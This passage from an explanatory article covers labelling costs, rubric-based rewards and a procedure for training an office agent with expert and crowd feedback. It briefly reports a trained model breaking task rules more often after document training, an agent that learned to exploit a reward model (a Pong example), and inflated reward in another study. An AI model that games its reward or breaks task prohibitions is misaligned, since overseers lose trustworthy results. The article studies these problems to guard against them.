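A communications expert told bianet, a Turkish news site, that her client sharply cut the time allowed for each task and withheld pay for work that ran over. She said the rubrics kept changing and the team leaders rarely answered questions. Software engineers needed 30 to 40 minutes to mark the errors in one agent's record for *TRAIL*, so an annotator who would lose their pay after 20 minutes has a reason to skip steps. If a rubric changes halfway through a project, identical attempts can get different labels.

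Neither account measures the quality of the labels, and two workers are too few to show how common these conditions are. A developer can guard against both problems by timing a few experts before setting a deadline and recording which version of the rubric each labeller used.

### What expert-written tasks taught one model

In *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super*, Mehta and Chen (2026) trained five copies of the model, each on a different set of expert-built tasks: coding, detailed written requests, office work with tools, charts, and documents. Both work at Surge AI, which sells the tasks. Hidden tests graded the coding tasks, and a language model graded the rest against experts' rubrics or answers.

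After training on office work, the model's pass rate on AutomationBench, another group's test of office work, rose from 14.8% to 27.5%. Programs grade this test, so the model can't have gained by learning what the training grader scored highly. That is harder to rule out for the largest gain, from 10.4% to 24.2% on questions about documents. Surge AI built that test, and the same language model graded it and the training, with the same instructions.

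Mehta and Chen show that expert-written tasks can improve a strong model. They didn't train a copy of the model on a similar number of machine-written tasks, though, so their results don't show that experts had to write the tasks.

The copy trained on documents also did better on AutomationBench, although its training involved no office tools. But it broke the tasks' rules more often.

| Training tasks | Gain in tasks passed | Broke a rule, before | Broke a rule, after |
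|---|---|---|---|
| Office work with tools | 12.7 points | 37.3% | 32.5% |
| Documents | 8.0 points | 34.7% | 40.0% |

A likely reason is that the rubrics for office work listed what the agent must not change, and a forbidden change reduced the reward to zero or below. An agent answering questions about a document has nothing to damage. The two sets differed in other ways too, so the prohibitions may not explain the whole difference.

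For documents and written requests, the reward combined the rubric's criteria as

$$R = \frac{c + 0.5a}{1.5}$$

Here c is the share of criteria that the attempt meets, and a is 1 if it meets all of them and 0 otherwise. With ten criteria, meeting nine earns 0.9 / 1.5, or 0.6, and meeting all ten earns 1. The last criterion is worth 0.4, six times as much as any of the others. This encourages the agent to finish the job but makes the reward sensitive to mistakes in the rubric. If one criterion is impossible to meet, no attempt can earn the bonus. For the written requests, the bonus caused most of the difference in reward between attempts at the same task.

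Expert rubrics do contain such mistakes. In an audit of the document test, language models flagged 49 criteria as broken and another 27 as unclear. After corrections, the trained model's score rose from 24.2% to 31.0% and the original model's from 10.4% to 12.4%, so the faulty criteria had hidden part of the improvement from training.

### A budget with invented prices

Suppose a developer has $100,000 for feedback on an office agent. A crowd worker charges $5 to judge one attempt. An expert charges $500 to write a task with a checker, and the agent can attempt each task 1,000 times. These prices are invented and exclude the cost of computing.

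A budget of $100,000 buys 20,000 crowd judgements at $5 each or 200 expert tasks at $500 each. The expert tasks can be used to grade 200,000 attempts, at 50 cents each. An expert task is cheaper than crowd judgements once the agent has made more than 100 useful attempts at it ($500 / $5).

The crowd judgements can be reused, though, because a reward model trained on 20,000 of them can score any number of new attempts, including attempts at tasks that nobody has labelled. Its scores are guesses, and the agent may learn to exploit them, as the Pong player did. A checker gives more dependable scores but works only for its own task, and 200 tasks may not cover much of what an office needs. Breadth matters, since *Nemotron 3 Super* found that training in a single environment made the model much worse at other things.

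| What the developer buys | Attempts graded for $100,000 | Cost per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| One crowd judgement per attempt | 20,000 | $5 |
| Five crowd judgements per attempt | 4,000 | $25 |
| Expert tasks, each useful for 1,000 attempts | 200,000 | $0.50 |
| Expert tasks, each useful for 50 attempts | 10,000 | $10 |
| Expert judgements at $75 each | 1,333 | $75 |

### When the comparison reverses

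The fourth row of the table describes tasks that go out of date. The checker can stop working if the office changes its calendar software or its rules on who can move meetings. A task also stops being useful once the agent has learned to pass it every time. If that happens after 50 attempts, the expert task costs twice as much per attempt as a crowd worker would.

Subjective goals are another exception, because an expert may be unable to write a check for them. Mercor hired comedians from the *Harvard Lampoon*, a humour magazine, to write rubrics for jokes. According to Gold, the company's chief executive concluded that humour varies too much between places, and that the work needed people who understood each audience. If people have to judge every attempt, the prices to compare are $5 for a crowd worker and $75 for an expert. Fifteen crowd workers from the intended audience may then be more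 useful than one comedian. They probably wouldn't be more useful than one lawyer for judging a legal letter, since most of them could miss the same mistake.

A faulty checker can produce many unreliable scores, whereas a crowd worker who clicks the wrong button spoils only one label. Suppose 30% of 200 expert tasks are faulty, about the share that OpenAI estimated for SWE-bench Pro. Then 60 tasks would give unreliable scores, and each could do so 1,000 times.

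A second expert could review each task for $150, and might find and repair two thirds of the faulty ones. At $650 per task, the developer can afford 153 tasks, of which about 138 would be sound. Without review, 140 of the 200 would be sound. Review would therefore yield nearly as many sound tasks while reducing the number of faulty ones from 60 to about 15.

A developer could split the budget to use each kind of labeller where it is most useful. For example, a developer with $100,000 could spend $65,000 on 100 reviewed tasks, $20,000 on 4,000 crowd judgements, and $15,000 on expert judgements of 200 attempts. The developer can use the expert judgements to test the other labellers. The right split depends on how much of the agent's work a program can check.

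### A procedure for an office agent

1. Decide what a program can check. It can check the booking itself, but people have to judge whether the message to Dmitri sounds polite. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* describes a similar division, with some attempts going to checkers and others to a reward model. NVIDIA's guide also recommends choosing the training method by the kind of feedback available. Neither tests this against another approach, so this step rests on current practice and reasoning.

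2. Have experts write the tasks, the checks and a reference set of attempts with carefully verified labels. Mehta and Chen's gains support using expert-written tasks, and their results on broken rules are a reason to include prohibitions. Experts may be able to start from a language model's draft. In *RUBAS* (2026), a study of agent safety, rubrics that people had revised were generally stricter than those from language models, probably because people tightened vague or lenient criteria. The six experts who wrote rubrics for *ARISE-RL* (2026), a study of travel-planning and research agents, had to make each criterion a single claim with a clear condition for passing. That rule rests on reasoning alone, but it should make disagreements easier to locate. The audits of SWE-bench are good evidence that a second expert should then look for correct solutions that the checker would reject.

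3. Give crowd workers the judgements that they can make from what they see. They can tell whether an invitation has the right date or whether a reply sounds rude. The robot and driving studies support this for visible behaviour, and in *Uni-RLHF* crowd workers matched the researchers' labels closely after seeing examples and passing a filter. No study has shown that they can replace experts on long office records, so a developer should try both groups on the reference set first.

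4. Show people the results before asking for a judgement. The labeller should see the finished calendar and the sent mail as well as the agent's report. The shopping study supports this, but it tested chatbots, so its relevance to office agents is partly a matter of reasoning. For an action that is hard to undo, or whose results the agent can manipulate, an expert should approve the step in advance.

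5. Collect judgements on what the current policy does. An agent that has stopped inviting the wrong Dmitri may have started sending duplicate invitations, and old labels won't cover that. The Pong and kart-racing experiments both support this step. The developer should also replace tasks that the agent always passes or always fails. For its customer service data, *Nemotron 3 Super* dropped scenarios in which all 16 attempts had the same result.

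6. Vary the tools and instructions. In one test for *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning*, an early version of the model solved 71.3% of SWE-bench Verified tasks with one harness, the software that connects a model to its tools, and 48.4% with another. Extra training raised the second figure to 61.8% and hardly changed the first. Only 10% of that training consisted of trajectories from many harnesses, so the variety may not be the cause. Mehta and Chen's coding model gained 6.3 points on a set of command-line tasks in a harness from its training, but only 1.6 points in an unfamiliar one, which could be chance. The harmlessness training with unused tools points the same way. For an office agent, the developer could rename tools, change the order of their descriptions, and include requests that leave out information.

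7. Measure each labeller's accuracy by type of task. The manager's assistant may be excellent at spotting a badly timed meeting and poor at checking an expense claim. The evidence for matching labellers to tasks comes from simulated teachers, so applying it to people rests on reasoning. Small samples also limit what a developer can learn. With 50 reference attempts of one type, a labeller who is right 80% of the time has a standard error of nearly 6 points, so a difference of 5 points between two people means little.

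8. Keep a separate test that never contributes to training. It should include new tasks, and preferably some with tools that the agent hasn't used. Mehta and Chen removed training tasks from any software project that appeared in their main coding benchmarks, which makes it less likely that the model had practised on the same code. The test also needs a different grader where possible, like the extra tests that exposed the inflated reward in Zhang's study. For the office agent, the developer should ask an expert to inspect the calendar, the sent mail and the trajectory for a sample of passes.
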